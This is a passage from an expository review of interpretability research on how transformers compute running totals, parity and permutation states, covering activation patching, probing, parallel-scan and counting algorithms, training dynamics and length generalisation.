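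They also used a control patch in which the donor had different digits but the same borrow, and the affected digit never changed. This control carries over well to running totals, where the donor has different numbers but the same total. Without this control, a researcher could mistake the disturbance that any patch causes for the effect of changing the sum.

Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, used several controls of this kind on the language model Gemma 2-2B. The task was to continue a three-word pattern, such as repeating the first word at the end. Without examples, the model followed this rule 1 per cent of the time. Copying in the outputs of 16 attention heads from a run with ten examples raised the figure to 56 per cent. Copying the outputs of randomly chosen heads outside the circuit left it below 1 per cent.

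Some donors followed the same rule as the receiving input but shared no words with it. In Llama 3.1-8B, patching the heads that represent the rule worked as well from these donors as from matching ones, with 83 per cent accuracy for both when the receiving input had one example. In Gemma, the unrelated donors produced about two thirds of the effect, which suggests that its heads also carry some information about the particular words. In a running-total model, patching from the donor 3, 3, −1, −1, −1, −1 could test whether the head also carries information about the individual numbers.

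Wessel also added a single vector for the rule to Gemma's residual stream, which raised accuracy without examples to 86 per cent, compared with 0.5 per cent for random vectors of the same length. In a small model, the random vector should be made perpendicular to u, because the two can otherwise overlap substantially by chance. A random vector typically has only about 2 per cent of its length along any given direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, but about 20 per cent in McDougall's 24 channels. There, a random vector 0.3 times as long as u would typically shift the apparent mean by about 0.06, more than the gap between neighbouring totals at position 20.

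## How is a running total built up over several layers?

McDougall's model has a single attention layer, so it has to collect the whole prefix at once. A deeper transformer can instead add up parts of the sequence in its early layers and combine the partial sums later. At least three algorithms could do this, and they differ in how many layers they need and whether they would still work for an operation in which order matters.

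### Three algorithms on eight numbers

With two more numbers, the running example becomes 0, +1, −3, +2, +1, +1, −1, +2, and its totals are 0, 1, −2, 0, 1, 2, 1, 3.

The step-by-step algorithm runs one step of a recurrent program's loop in each layer. The first total is the first number. Layer 1 adds it to the number at position 2, layer 2 adds the result to the number at position 3, and so on until layer 7 computes the total at position 8. Each new total takes one layer, so 100 numbers would need 99 layers, while GPT-2 small has 12.

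A parallel scan updates all positions at the same time. In round 1, each position adds the value held one place to its left. In round 2, it adds the value held two places to its left, and in round 3, the value held four places to its left.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 0 | +1 | −3 | +2 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +2 |
| After round 1 | 0 | 1 | −2 | −1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
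| After round 2 | 0 | 1 | −2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| After round 3 | 0 | 1 | −2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

After round 2, position 8 holds the sum of the last four numbers, +1, +1, −1 and +2. Round 3 adds the value at position 4, which is the sum of the first four. Eight numbers take three rounds and 100 numbers take seven. One transformer layer can do a round if a head at each position splits its attention equally between that position and the one being added, and the MLP doubles the average. Positions with nothing far enough to their left can attend to a start token that counts as 0.

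The count-first algorithm uses the uniform attention described earlier to find the total, then reduces it modulo p. At position 8, a mean of 3/8 gives a total of 3, so the parity is odd. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* proves that one layer is enough for parity, because attention can compute the prefix sum and the MLP can take the remainder. Longer sequences don't need more layers, but they do need a larger MLP, unless its units use a periodic function such as a sine.

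In the modular version of the task, a scan's advantage is that it needs much less precision, although it takes more layers. If the MLP reduces the result modulo p after each round, every stored value lies between 0 and p − 1. With p = 17, two such values have only 33 possible sums, whether the sequence has eight numbers or 8,000. Neighbouring sums differ by 1/2 in the head's average, however long the sequence is.

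The algorithms also differ in which operations they can handle. The step-by-step algorithm works for any update rule. A scan preserves order but requires the operation to be associative, meaning that grouping doesn't affect the result. The count-first algorithm also requires that order doesn't affect the result. Addition meets both conditions, but rearranging objects is only associative. For example, swapping the first two of the objects A, B, C and then the last two gives B, C, A, while making the same swaps in the opposite order gives C, A, B. A count of the swaps is the same in both cases and so can't determine the result, but a scan can because it keeps the swaps in order.

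*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* extends the scan to every system with a fixed, finite set of states and an update rule. Each vector stores a map from each possible starting state of a block of inputs to the resulting end state. These maps can be combined in any grouping, so the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input length. The paper also proves that a constant number of layers is enough for a large class of systems, including modular sums and rearrangements of up to four objects. Rearrangements of five objects fall outside this class. No transformer of constant depth and reasonable size and precision can track them unless the complexity classes TC⁰ and NC¹ are equal, which most researchers doubt.

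### A running total as an intermediate result

A prefix sum can also help with a task in which order matters. The grid world in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* is a line of cells with a wall at each end, and a move into a wall has no effect. Suppose there are four cells, the agent starts in cell 2, and the moves are +1, +1, +1, −1, −1. The prefix sums are 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, which without walls would put the agent in cells 3, 4, 5, 4, 3. There is no cell 5, so the third move has no effect and the agent visits cells 3, 4, 4, 3, 2.

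The paper's construction corrects for the walls in two layers. The first computes the prefix sum of the moves. The second finds when the agent was last at a wall and adds the change in the prefix sum since then to that wall's position. Here the agent was last at a wall after the third move, in cell 4, when the sum was 3. The sum is now 1, so the agent has moved two cells back, to cell 2. The two-layer version relies on max-pooling, which standard transformers lack. Without it, the MLP has to be deeper or, for a long line of cells, much wider.

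The paper also reports training GPT-2-style models of one to 16 layers on 19 systems, with sequences of 100 inputs. For every system, the best of 20 training runs exceeded 99 per cent accuracy. In a successful grid-world model, a first-layer head attended uniformly to all earlier moves, and fourth-layer heads attended to the latest visits to the left or right wall. This matches the construction well, but the evidence consists of attention patterns, and the paper explicitly does not claim that its trained networks carry out the algorithms in its proofs.

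### What each algorithm should look like under patching

*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) describes prefix patching, a form of activation patching that can distinguish the three algorithms. The clean and corrupted sequences differ only in their first item, and the researcher restores the clean residual stream at every position from 1 to t after a chosen layer.

The following counts are how many leading positions the researcher has to patch to restore the answer at position 8. They are derived for idealised algorithms running on eight numbers.

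| Patch applied after layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Parallel scan | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Count first | 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

In the step-by-step algorithm, information about the first number moves one position to the right in each layer. In the scan, it reaches position 8 through positions 2 and 4. Position 1 still holds the first number after round 1, but no later step on the path to position 8 reads it from there, so patching position 1 alone no longer affects position 8. In the count-first algorithm, the first attention layer moves the information directly to position 8.

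The same table predicts probing results, because each entry is also the number of positions that already hold their finished total. A probe trained on a given layer should be reliable at that many of the eight positions. The prediction is clearest for modular totals, since a partial sum gives no information about the remainder of the full total. A probe for the sign would do fairly well before the totals are complete, because the sum of the last few numbers often has the same sign as the full total. This would make it harder to tell a straight curve from a doubling one.

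Patching shows how far information has travelled, but not what form it takes. A model could copy its inputs in blocks of doubling length and add them all up in the last layer. It would leave the same patching pattern as a scan, but the probe would find no finished totals until that layer. Li and colleagues note more generally that their signatures are necessary but not sufficient, so a model that shows an algorithm's signature may be doing something more complicated.

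### Two mechanisms for tracking permutations

Li and colleagues generated a million different sequences of 100 permutations. The permutations rearranged three objects in one version of the task and five in the other. At each position, the model had to output the arrangement reached so far. Most experiments started from Pythia-160M, a small language model already trained on general text. Others used larger and smaller Pythia and GPT-2 models, some trained from scratch.

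The patching results fell into two groups. Some models showed the doubling pattern of a scan, which Li and colleagues call the associative algorithm. The others showed a mixture, which they call the parity-associative algorithm. Neither group matched the step-by-step pattern or the pure count-first pattern. Two training runs that differed only in the order of the data could end up in different groups.

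The mixed algorithm contains a prefix sum. Any permutation can be made from swaps of two objects, and it is odd or even according to whether the number of swaps is odd or even. The parity of the current arrangement is the sum of the parities of all the permutations so far, modulo 2. In the proposed algorithm, a model first computes this parity in a fixed number of early layers and then uses a scan to work out the rest of the arrangement.

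To test this, Li and colleagues split the patching pairs by whether the clean and corrupted answers had the same parity. When the parities matched, both groups of models showed the doubling pattern. When they differed, the associative models still showed it, but the parity-associative models showed roughly the count-first pattern. Patching the early layers of the parity-associative models gave predictions with the clean parity. After about layers 3 to 5, patching an earlier stretch of the sequence left the predictions with the corrupted parity, even when it restored other information about the arrangement.

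The probing results were consistent with this. In both groups, the accuracy of a linear probe for the arrangement rose roughly exponentially with depth. In the parity-associative models, a probe could also read the parity from fairly early layers. After about the second layer, the probe for three objects gave the correct arrangement a probability of 1/3. This is the expected value if only the parity is known, because three of the six arrangements have each parity. In the associative models, a linear probe could read the parity only in the final layer or not at all.

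The parity-associative models also had early heads that attended mainly to odd permutations. Li and colleagues scored each head by the share of sequence lengths at which it gave significantly more attention to odd permutations than to even ones. In a model for three objects, the two highest scores were 90 and 86 per cent. No head in the corresponding associative model scored above 4 per cent. These heads select the inputs to be counted, but, as in the bracket-counting models, they would also need to give some attention to another token for their output to reflect the number of odd permutations.

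Parity is the only running total in this task, and the parity-associative models appear to compute it without a scan. The associative models may have no separate running total.

Both groups of models were accurate up to roughly the length of their training sequences, and then their accuracy fell sharply. The associative models began to get the arrangement and its parity wrong at the same length, while the parity-associative models got the parity right up to a longer length than the arrangement. The associative models generally stayed accurate on longer sequences than the parity-associative models did.

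Pythia models pretrained on text tended to learn the associative algorithm, while those without pretraining tended to learn the parity-associative one. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two algorithms whether or not they had been pretrained. Model size made little difference in either family. When the researchers first trained Pythia models to predict only the parity, even the pretrained ones consistently learned the parity-associative algorithm.

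### Models that hold counts instead of products

A perfect scan doubles the length it can handle with every added layer. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, trained Pythia-style models with different numbers of layers on permutations of three objects, using eight random starting points for each depth. They recorded the position at which accuracy first fell below 98 per cent:

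| Layers | 3 | 4 | 7 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median position | 6.5 | 9 | 15 | 39 |
| Reach of a perfect scan | 8 | 16 | 128 | 4,096 |

Depth clearly helped, but the models stayed well short of doubling. Most of them learned parity first, and they trained for only 10,000 steps, compared with about 140,000 in Li and colleagues' experiments. The figures therefore reflect early training, and more steps might have brought the models closer to the scan's reach.

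Another of Zhang and Li's tasks gives stronger evidence against assuming that a model uses a scan. In this task, three-layer GPT-2-style models track the orientation of a square, and each input is either a quarter-turn r or a reflection s. Order matters because a reflection reverses the direction in which later turns count. The obvious solution is to store the combined effect of all the moves so far, called the prefix product, which a scan can compute.

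With only these two moves, however, counting is enough. If the k-th turn is at position p, then p − k reflections come before it, so its position helps to determine whether it is added or subtracted. The final orientation depends only on whether three counts are odd or even: the turns, the turns at even positions, and the reflections. The models reached at least 99.9 per cent accuracy, but did no better than chance when Zhang and Li removed the position encoding.

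Linear regressions on the input to the last layer recovered the running counts of turns at odd and even positions, with R² between 0.97 and 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. The parities of these counts became readable only in the last layer, as expected if the network computes the counts first and then reduces them modulo 2.

To find out whether the models used these counts, Zhang and Li patched from a donor sequence that differed from the original in two moves, one at an odd position and one at an even position. At both, the donor had a reflection in place of a turn or the reverse. The test depends on the fact that each combination of changes gives a different answer, as in this worked example:

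| Moves | What differs from the original | Final orientation |
|---|---|---|
| r r s r s r | nothing | half-turn |
| r r r r s r | position 3 (odd) | one reflection |
| r r s s s r | position 4 (even) | a different reflection |
| r r r s s r | both | unchanged square |

They then copied over the donor's states at odd positions only. If each state held the prefix product, every state after both changes would reflect both, and the output should move towards the answer in the last row. A state between the two changes would reflect only the earlier one, so the result would also depend on which change came first. If the last layer instead takes the odd count from odd positions and the even count from even positions, the patch should transfer only the odd change, and the output should move towards the answer in the second row, whichever change came first.

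The outputs matched the counting prediction. They moved towards the answer for the odd change and never towards the answer for the even change, and the answer for both changes did not appear. The output moved further as the researchers patched more of the odd positions. This gradual shift suggests that the last layer collects information from many positions, as an averaging head would. A model that reads the complete result from one recent position should switch answers when that position is patched.

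Patching the odd positions before the final one produced the new answer at a rate of only 0.21 to 0.69, because the final position also holds counts from the original sequence. Patching that position too raised the rate to between 0.76 and 1.00 at positions 32 and 64 in eight models. The rate for the wrong kind of change was at most 0.03.

Zhang and Li then set 18 criteria before repeating the test on two newly trained models. One model met all 18 and the other met 14. One of the four misses was a rate of 0.760 at position 64, where the criterion was 0.80. The other three concerned margins of 0.004 to 0.06 at position 100. The replication supports the counting account, but the size of the effect is less reliable than its direction, especially late in the sequence.

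Adding a third move gave further support. A move that does nothing shifts every later turn to a position of the opposite parity without changing the square, so these position-based counts no longer determine the answer. Three models trained with this move stayed accurate only for the first 23 to 26 positions. When the third move was instead a three-quarter turn, the counts would still have been enough, but two models were accurate for only 38 and 24 positions, so training does not always find a counting solution when one exists.

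### One running total inside another

Another task in the same study contains an ordinary running total of positive and negative steps. Each input changes either X or Y by +1 or −1, and the model has to report both totals at every position. It also has to report a third number, Z. Whenever Y changes, Z changes by the current value of X, with the same sign as the change in Y. Two steps of +1 in X followed by one in Y therefore give Z = 2. If the step in Y comes first, Z stays at 0. In symbols, with v_i as the change in Y at step i,

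Z_t = X_0 · v_1 + X_1 · v_2 + ... + X_{t−1} · v_t

where X_0 = 0. Z is a prefix sum whose terms depend on another prefix sum, so a model can't obtain it from the final counts alone.

Zhang and Li trained three four-layer transformers on sequences of 100 inputs. From position 17 onwards, X and Y were both correct 100.00 per cent of the time, and all three numbers were correct about 98 per cent of the time. Predicting X and Y is the exact version of the running-total task. However, the totals were usually small, since the standard deviation of X is only about 7 at position 100.

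A single linear probe on the normalised output of the second layer recovered the running total X at positions 16 to 100 with an R² between 0.994 and 0.999. A probe with access only to the running mean would have to multiply it by the same factor at every position, which would give an R² of only about 0.78 for positions spread evenly over this range. The models had therefore mostly converted the mean into a total by the end of the second layer, possibly with help from the normalisation step.

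The researchers also looked for a direction in the output of the first layer's attention heads that corresponded to a larger X, and moved the activations along it. As the formula for Z requires, the predicted Z rose when the current input increased Y, fell when it decreased Y, and changed much less when the input affected only X. When they changed the activations at two positions, the effect on Z was close to the sum of the separate effects, differing by at most 0.30. Zhang and Li do not claim to have found the complete circuit, but the experiment shows that later layers respond to information about a running total that the first layer has gathered.

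### From permutations to sums

Zhang and Li also compared tasks, including addition modulo 8, in which every possible change of state can occur as an input. Three four-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 8 gave the correct running total at 98.6 to 99.5 per cent of positions from 17 to 100. Models with the same design and number of training steps, trained on permutations of three objects, got the arrangement right only 33 per cent of the time but its parity right 99.9 per cent of the time. They had learned the parity, which is a sum modulo 2, and were in effect guessing among the three arrangements with that parity.

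A theorem in the paper helps to explain the comparison. It concerns models that use only how often each input has occurred, not the order. When such a model tracks permutations of three or more objects, it can always determine only the parity of the final arrangement, provided that every permutation can occur and there are at least three inputs. For sums, the counts determine the whole answer. A model trained on running totals therefore does not need the scan that Li and colleagues found, and evidence that language models use one for permutations does not establish that they use one for sums.

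High accuracy on sums modulo 8 doesn't show which algorithm a model uses either. In the permutation task, shuffling the inputs exposes a model that ignores order, but here it can't distinguish a scan from a count, because shuffling doesn't change the total under either method. The parity models in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* did worse on sequences with unusual numbers of 1s, which is some behavioural evidence for counting.

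Tests of the modulo-8 models confirm one limit of averaging. The models had no start token and used rotary position encodings, so two identical inputs produced the same output at position 2 as at position 1. When Zhang and Li tried all 64 pairs of inputs, the models failed only on the seven that repeat a nonzero number. This limit applies to a scan as well as a count.

Prefix patching could distinguish between the algorithms in a model trained to add, but the result may not match either row of the earlier table, because a head can average three neighbouring blocks as easily as two, and the MLP can then multiply by three. For nine numbers, the researcher would have to patch one, three and then all nine positions to restore the last answer. If the blocks are large enough to cover the whole prefix, the scan becomes the count-first algorithm. For sums, the two algorithms are therefore the ends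 of a range, and a trained model could fall anywhere between them.

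## Which mechanism does training find, and does it work on longer sequences?

A proof that a transformer can compute something usually gives one set of weights that does it. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps, so it may find a different solution or none. Any solution it finds may also work only for sequences about as long as those in training.

### Majority votes without uniform attention

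The majority task asks whether more than half the bits in a sequence are 1s. It is a version of the sign task in which each 1 counts as +1 and each 0 as −1. William Merrill, Ashish Sabharwal and Noah Smith proved in 2022 that one attention layer can solve it with query and key weights of zero, which make attention uniform. *What Transformers Learn When They Solve MAJORITY* (Elimadi, 2026), a blog post that has not been peer reviewed, tests whether training finds this solution.

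The network has one attention head, and each of its vectors is a single number. It has no MLP, position encoding, layer normalisation or residual connection. It averages the attention outputs over all positions and passes the average to a linear classifier. Elimadi trained it with Adam on 1,000 sequences of 11 bits. In all ten runs, it classified every 301-bit test sequence correctly.

Attention was not uniform in any of these runs. Each token scored tokens with its own value at about +0.55 and the others at about −0.55. The softmax turns this gap of 1.10 into a weight ratio of about 3 to 1. In the sequence 1, 1, 0, each 1 would output 5/7 and the 0 would output −1/5, which average to 0.41. Uniform attention would give an average of 1/3, which has the same sign.

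Elimadi leaves open why the gap settles at 1.10, but the architecture suggests an answer. Suppose tokens of the same value get r times the weight of the others. For nearly balanced sequences, the final average then responds to a change in the share of 1s more strongly than under uniform attention, by a factor of

1 + 2(r − 1) / (r + 1)²

This factor peaks at 1.25 when r = 3, and the natural logarithm of 3 is 1.10. Favouring tokens of the same value therefore makes close votes easier to tell apart, and training seems to stop where a larger gap would no longer help. The formula is derived rather than measured, but it would explain why all ten runs ended near the same value.

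Elimadi concludes that gradient descent finds a different mechanism from the one in the proof. That is true of this network, but the network averages over all positions after attention, so it doesn't need uniform attention. Averaging the embeddings without any attention would be enough.

A causal model that answers at every position has no such later step. At the third position of the sequence 0, 0, 1, the learned head would weight the three bits by 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5. Its output would be +1/5, which indicates a majority of 1s although two of the three bits are 0s. A direct path could correct this by subtracting 1/2 when the current bit is 1 and adding 1/2 when it is 0. With integers from −3 to +3, no fixed correction works, because the error depends on which numbers came before. Elimadi's result is therefore compatible with the uniform head in McDougall's model.

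The choice of optimiser had a large effect. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses one step size for all weights, stayed at chance with one-number vectors. It began to learn with vectors of 15 numbers, but never exceeded about 95 per cent accuracy at length 301. Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, was perfect with vectors of up to 52 numbers and then became less reliable. With 1,024 numbers, six of ten runs failed and the average accuracy was 73.5 per cent.

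Elimadi suggests that Adam works better than SGD because the two attention scores have to move in opposite directions, but doesn't report testing this or searching for a better SGD step size. Elimadi also calls the optimiser Adam in some places and AdamW, a version with weight decay, in others, so the role of weight decay is unclear.

Elimadi also tried saturated attention, the kind used in the 2022 proof, which splits all the weight evenly among the tokens with the highest score. With 1,000 odd-length training sequences, five of ten runs succeeded. Training became reliable with 10,000 or more sequences, but the networks still favoured tokens of the same value. Saturated attention is uniform only if the two scores are exactly equal, which training in small steps is very unlikely to achieve.

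### How ties shift the threshold

A sequence of even length can contain equal numbers of 0s and 1s. Elimadi labelled these ties "no majority of 1s" and compared five training sets by testing the resulting models on sequences of 100 bits.

| Training sequences | Share of ties | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Odd length | 0% | 95.5% |
| Even length, random | about 22% | 70.9% |
| Even length, ties removed, balanced answers | 0% | 95.8% |
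| Even length, ties removed, unbalanced answers | 0% | 95.8% |
| Even length, extra ties, balanced answers | 30% | 54.5% |

Even the figures near 96 per cent may come from networks that correctly classify every sequence with a majority. About 8 per cent of random 100-bit sequences are ties, and this network must give all of them the same answer. If the test included ties, an otherwise perfect network would score either 100 or 92 per cent, depending on that answer.

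According to Elimadi, ties do damage because they don't push the network to attend to tokens of the same value, and because their label conflicts with that solution. A misplaced threshold for the share of 1s would explain the 70.9 per cent score at least as well. The share of ties implies that the training sequences had 12 bits, so the network must output "no" for six 1s and "yes" for seven. Any threshold between 50 and 58.3 per cent satisfies both. With a threshold halfway between, the network would wrongly output "no" for 100-bit sequences with 51 to 54 1s. These make up 27.6 per cent of random sequences, so it would score 72.4 per cent.

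On this account, the network measures the share of 1s correctly but has learned a threshold that suits only short sequences. Its accuracy should then fall steadily as sequences get longer, which is what Elimadi found. The account does not explain the drop to 54.5 per cent with extra ties, so ties probably interfere with training in another way.

### The plateau before a modular total

Training can also stall for a long time before it finds a mechanism. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu studied small transformers learning to compute running totals modulo 17 with their earlier answers visible. At first the loss hardly fell, and the model reliably got only the first total right, which is a copy of the first number. If the other 15 answers are no better than guesses, average accuracy is about 12 per cent.

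During this plateau, the model gave only a few different answers within each sequence. Its internal vectors at different output positions also became nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. Accuracy then rose suddenly, and the model ended up attending to the current input and the previous total, as described earlier.

To find the cause of the delay, Gopalani and Hu intervened in training on a different task, a moving-window sum. Each answer is the sum of only the current input and the one before it, modulo 17. The task differs from a running total, but it also requires attention to two particular tokens.

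- Multiplying the attention on the two correct tokens by 10 from the start shortened the plateau, while multiplying it by 0.5 or 0.2 made it much longer.
- When they copied the embeddings and attention weights from a trained model, froze them and retrained the other layers, the model learned much faster and without a significant plateau.
- Starting with a trained MLP or trained embeddings, but untrained attention, did not remove the plateau.

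Attention to the correct tokens also began to increase before the loss fell. In this task, learning to find the right tokens therefore takes most of the training time, and learning to add them is comparatively quick. The running total may be slow to learn for the same reason, since its last answer requires attention to two of 32 visible tokens, but the interventions did not test the running total.

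The main experiments used linear attention, which has no softmax, so its weights don't have to add up to 1. The plateau on the moving-window task was even longer with softmax attention.

A one-pass averaging head is easier to learn because it is nearly in place before training. Small initial weights produce attention scores near zero, so the head attends almost uniformly. The rest of the network can start learning the sign task from the running mean immediately, but for a modular total it must also learn to convert that mean into a remainder.

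### Why parity is hard to learn without intermediate steps

Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention*, studied how many examples a transformer needs to learn parity. In their task, the input has n bits, and the answer is the parity of a secret set of k of them. The set is the same in every example, and the model has to discover it. If the secret bits are 1, 2 and 4, the answer for the input 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 is 0, because those bits sum to 2, which is even. In the version with intermediate steps, the model also writes the parity of the first secret bit, then of the first two, and so on, which is a running total modulo 2.

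Wen and colleagues prove three results for a simplified transformer with k somewhat smaller than n:

1. One layer can represent the correct function without intermediate steps.
2. Learning it without steps takes a number of examples that grows exponentially with k. This applies to models of limited size that go through the data a fixed number of times.
3. With steps, one layer can learn it from a number of examples roughly proportional to n, ignoring logarithmic factors.

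The gap exists because, without steps and with k above 1, no single bit is correlated with the answer, so learning about one bit at a time doesn't help. With steps, each new parity depends on the previous parity and one more bit. Given the previous parity, that bit determines the answer, and training shifts the model's attention to that bit.

Experiments with standard GPT-2-style transformers agreed with the theory. With 30 input bits, up to four of them secret, the number of examples needed to learn without intermediate steps rose exponentially with k, the number of secret bits. With 100 input bits, a one-layer model with one head learned every tested k from 20 to 100 when trained with steps. Without steps, it used up the examples it was allowed before learning the task once k reached 4. When k is 100, the sum includes every bit, so the steps are a running total modulo 2 over the whole input.

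Repeating the same data made learning without steps possible. With 20 bits, six of them secret, most models reached perfect accuracy within 1,000 passes through 10,000 examples. With steps, training took only five passes. A larger model learned from 50,000 examples but failed with a million.

The exponential result does not carry over directly to prefix sums. There are 27,405 ways to choose four secret bits from 30, but a prefix sum uses every visible bit, so the model has no subset to find. A model that answers at each position also gets easy examples, since the first answer is a copy of the first bit and the second depends on only two bits. This fits the earlier finding by Cabannes and colleagues that small transformers could learn the parity of up to 32 bits without writing out the states.

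Parity remains difficult even when every bit counts, because the final parity is still uncorrelated with any single bit. Wen and colleagues also cite a 2024 result by Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin that a transformer needs large weights to represent parity, because flipping any one bit changes the answer.

### Why a fixed threshold fails on longer sequences

A model that computes the running mean perfectly can still fail on long sequences if it was trained on short ones. The fixed thresholds of ±1/(2N) described earlier work only up to position N. A sign model that learned them from sequences of up to 20 numbers answers "zero" when the mean is between −0.025 and +0.025. At position 100, totals of ±1 and ±2 also fall in that range, so the model wrongly answers "zero" for them.

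For independent numbers drawn evenly from −3 to +3, the calculated error rates are:

| Position | Nonzero totals called "zero" | Share of all sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | none | 0% |
| 100 | up to ±2 | 8% |
| 1,000 | up to about ±25 | 30% |
| 10,000 | up to about ±250 | 79% |

The typical total grows with the square root of the length, while the range of totals the model labels "zero" grows in proportion to the length. On long enough sequences, the model therefore labels almost everything "zero". Majority votes on odd-length sequences have no "zero" class, so a single threshold at exactly one half works at every length. This helps explain how Elimadi's networks could go from 11 bits to 301.

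Exact totals are even more sensitive to sequence length. If an MLP has learned to multiply the mean by the position only up to position 50, its training doesn't determine what it does at position 51. The correct total may also be a number the model has never had to output.

When earlier totals are visible, a longer sequence doesn't make the addition harder, but it can disrupt attention by changing how far back the model must look for the next input. All of Gopalani and Hu's running-total sequences had 16 numbers, so the next input to add was always 16 tokens before the latest total. With 20 numbers, it would be 20 tokens before, and a model that had learned to look back 16 tokens would read the wrong input.

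### Counting past the training length

Chang and Bisk (2024), in *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively*, trained transformers to output a count at every position. Sequences had up to 50 items in training and up to 100 in the main tests. In the simplest version every item was the letter a, so the answers were 1, 2, 3 and so on. No model got any count above 50 right, even after practice in reciting the numbers in order.

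In another version, each sequence began with a number, and the model counted on from there. Starting from 45, for example, it could output numbers above 50 after only a few items. The training data included every output up to 100, but no sequence had more than 50 items.

The table shows four-layer models' accuracy on sequences longer than those seen in training. Each figure comes from the best checkpoint of the best of five runs, so typical results may be lower.

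| Position encoding | Counting on from a given number | Counting modulo 10 | Counting the current symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 11.8% | 100% |
| Sine waves | 48.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Learned vector for each position | 51.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Rotary | 98.9% | 11.8% | 52.5% |
| One added number | 83.8% | 12.1% | 98.2% |

Only the rotary model came close to counting correctly on sequences twice as long as those in training, and it failed when Chang and Bisk tested it on sequences four times as long. They know of no general solution that it could have learned. By contrast, a one-layer LSTM, an older type of network that updates a memory at every step, counted perfectly in all their tasks.

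The perfect scores on counting modulo 10 do not show that a transformer can add numbers modulo 10. All the items were identical, so the model could get the count by subtracting the first item's position from the current position, modulo 10. Chang and Bisk found evidence for this in successful models, whose internal vectors clustered by position modulo 10. This method would not work if only some of the items had to be counted.

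In the last task, ten symbols appeared in mixed order and the model had to report how many times the current one had occurred so far. This is a prefix sum of 0s and 1s for each symbol. Chang and Bisk propose that the model finds the first token, computes the current symbol's share of the sequence, and converts that share into a count, much as in the start-token method described earlier. No symbol occurred more than ten times, even in the longer test sequences, so high accuracy shows that the models could handle more distractors but doesn't show that they could count higher.

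### Which running totals should generalise?

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, connect success on longer sequences to C-RASP, the counting language introduced earlier. They study an idealised learner that considers only transformers that give the correct answers on every input up to length n/2. It picks one that is close to the simplest, measured by layers, heads, numerical precision and weight size. If a C-RASP program can solve the task, then once n is large enough, the chosen transformer is also correct on every input up to length n.

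The proof works because the limit on complexity leaves only finitely many algorithms. Every incorrect one makes a mistake at some length, so the learner rejects it once n is large enough. The proof gives no bound on how large n must be, and it assumes a learner that fits all short inputs perfectly, not one trained in the ordinary way by gradient descent. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) still relies on this kind of idealised learner.

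The sign of a running total has a C-RASP program. For inputs from −3 to +3, the program counts how often each number has occurred, multiplies the counts by the numbers, and compares the positive and negative parts. The theory therefore predicts that a transformer trained to compute the sign will generalise to longer sequences. However, the theory allows MLP units that jump from 0 to 1, so even a tiny positive mean can change the answer. Trained ReLU units have a finite slope, so they can still have the threshold problem described above. Earlier experiments that Huang and colleagues cite are encouraging, because they found that transformers generalise well on checking brackets, which requires detecting a total of exactly zero.

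No C-RASP program computes parity or a total modulo any other p. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) notes that C-RASP contains no non-trivial finite group, and addition modulo p forms such a group. Extending C-RASP with periodic position information lets it check whether a string of identical symbols has even length. This agrees with Chang and Bisk's results on counting modulo 10, where the successful models had suitable position encodings. Even the extended version cannot compute parity when 0s and 1s are mixed.

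Huang and colleagues tested their predictions by training transformers on sequences of up to 50 tokens and testing them on sequences of 101 to 150. Of 17 sets of strings that a simple finite-state machine can recognise, they found programs in the extended language for 13 and proved that none exists for the other four. The models generalised to the longer sequences only for the 13 sets that had programs.

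Yang, Veseli and colleagues extended the theory with a method for deciding whether a given set of strings of this kind has a C-RASP program. In their tests on strings of similar lengths, the method predicted success better than earlier classifications. They compared strings built from the blocks ab and bbaa with strings built from ab and aabb. Every string in both sets has equal numbers of a's and b's, but transformers did well on longer strings from one set and poorly on longer strings from the other.

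If a sequence can contain at most 50 1s, a C-RASP program can check their parity by comparing the count with a list of the even numbers up to 50, so the theory predicts that transformers will generalize to longer sequences. But Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, report that transformers still fail. They attribute the failure to the number of training examples needed, and prove an upper bound on that number that is exponential in the length of the program.

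The length of the parity program grows in proportion to k, the largest allowed count, so the upper limit on the number of examples needed is exponential in k. A program that checks whether there are more than k 1s only needs to contain the number k, so its length grows with the logarithm of k and the limit is polynomial. In experiments, transformers generalised almost perfectly on this threshold task but failed on bounded parity at moderate values of k. Zetzsche and colleagues also prove that no program of logarithmic length exists for bounded parity, although an upper limit cannot prove that the task needs exponentially many examples.

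These limits apply only to restricted forms of C-RASP. For the full language, *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that no computable formula gives a training length that is always sufficient. A C-RASP program for a running total is therefore a reason to expect a transformer to generalise if its training sequences are long enough, but it doesn't guarantee that training on sequences of 50 numbers is enough for sequences of 100.

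## How does a large language model keep count of the characters in a line?

In the tasks described so far, the input contains the numbers or symbols that the model has to add up. To continue text with a fixed line width, a language model has to add up the lengths of the tokens, which the input doesn't include. For example, the model receives the word "called" only as an entry in its vocabulary, which doesn't show that the word has six letters. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) investigated how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They work at Anthropic, which developed the model, and outsiders can't inspect its activations.

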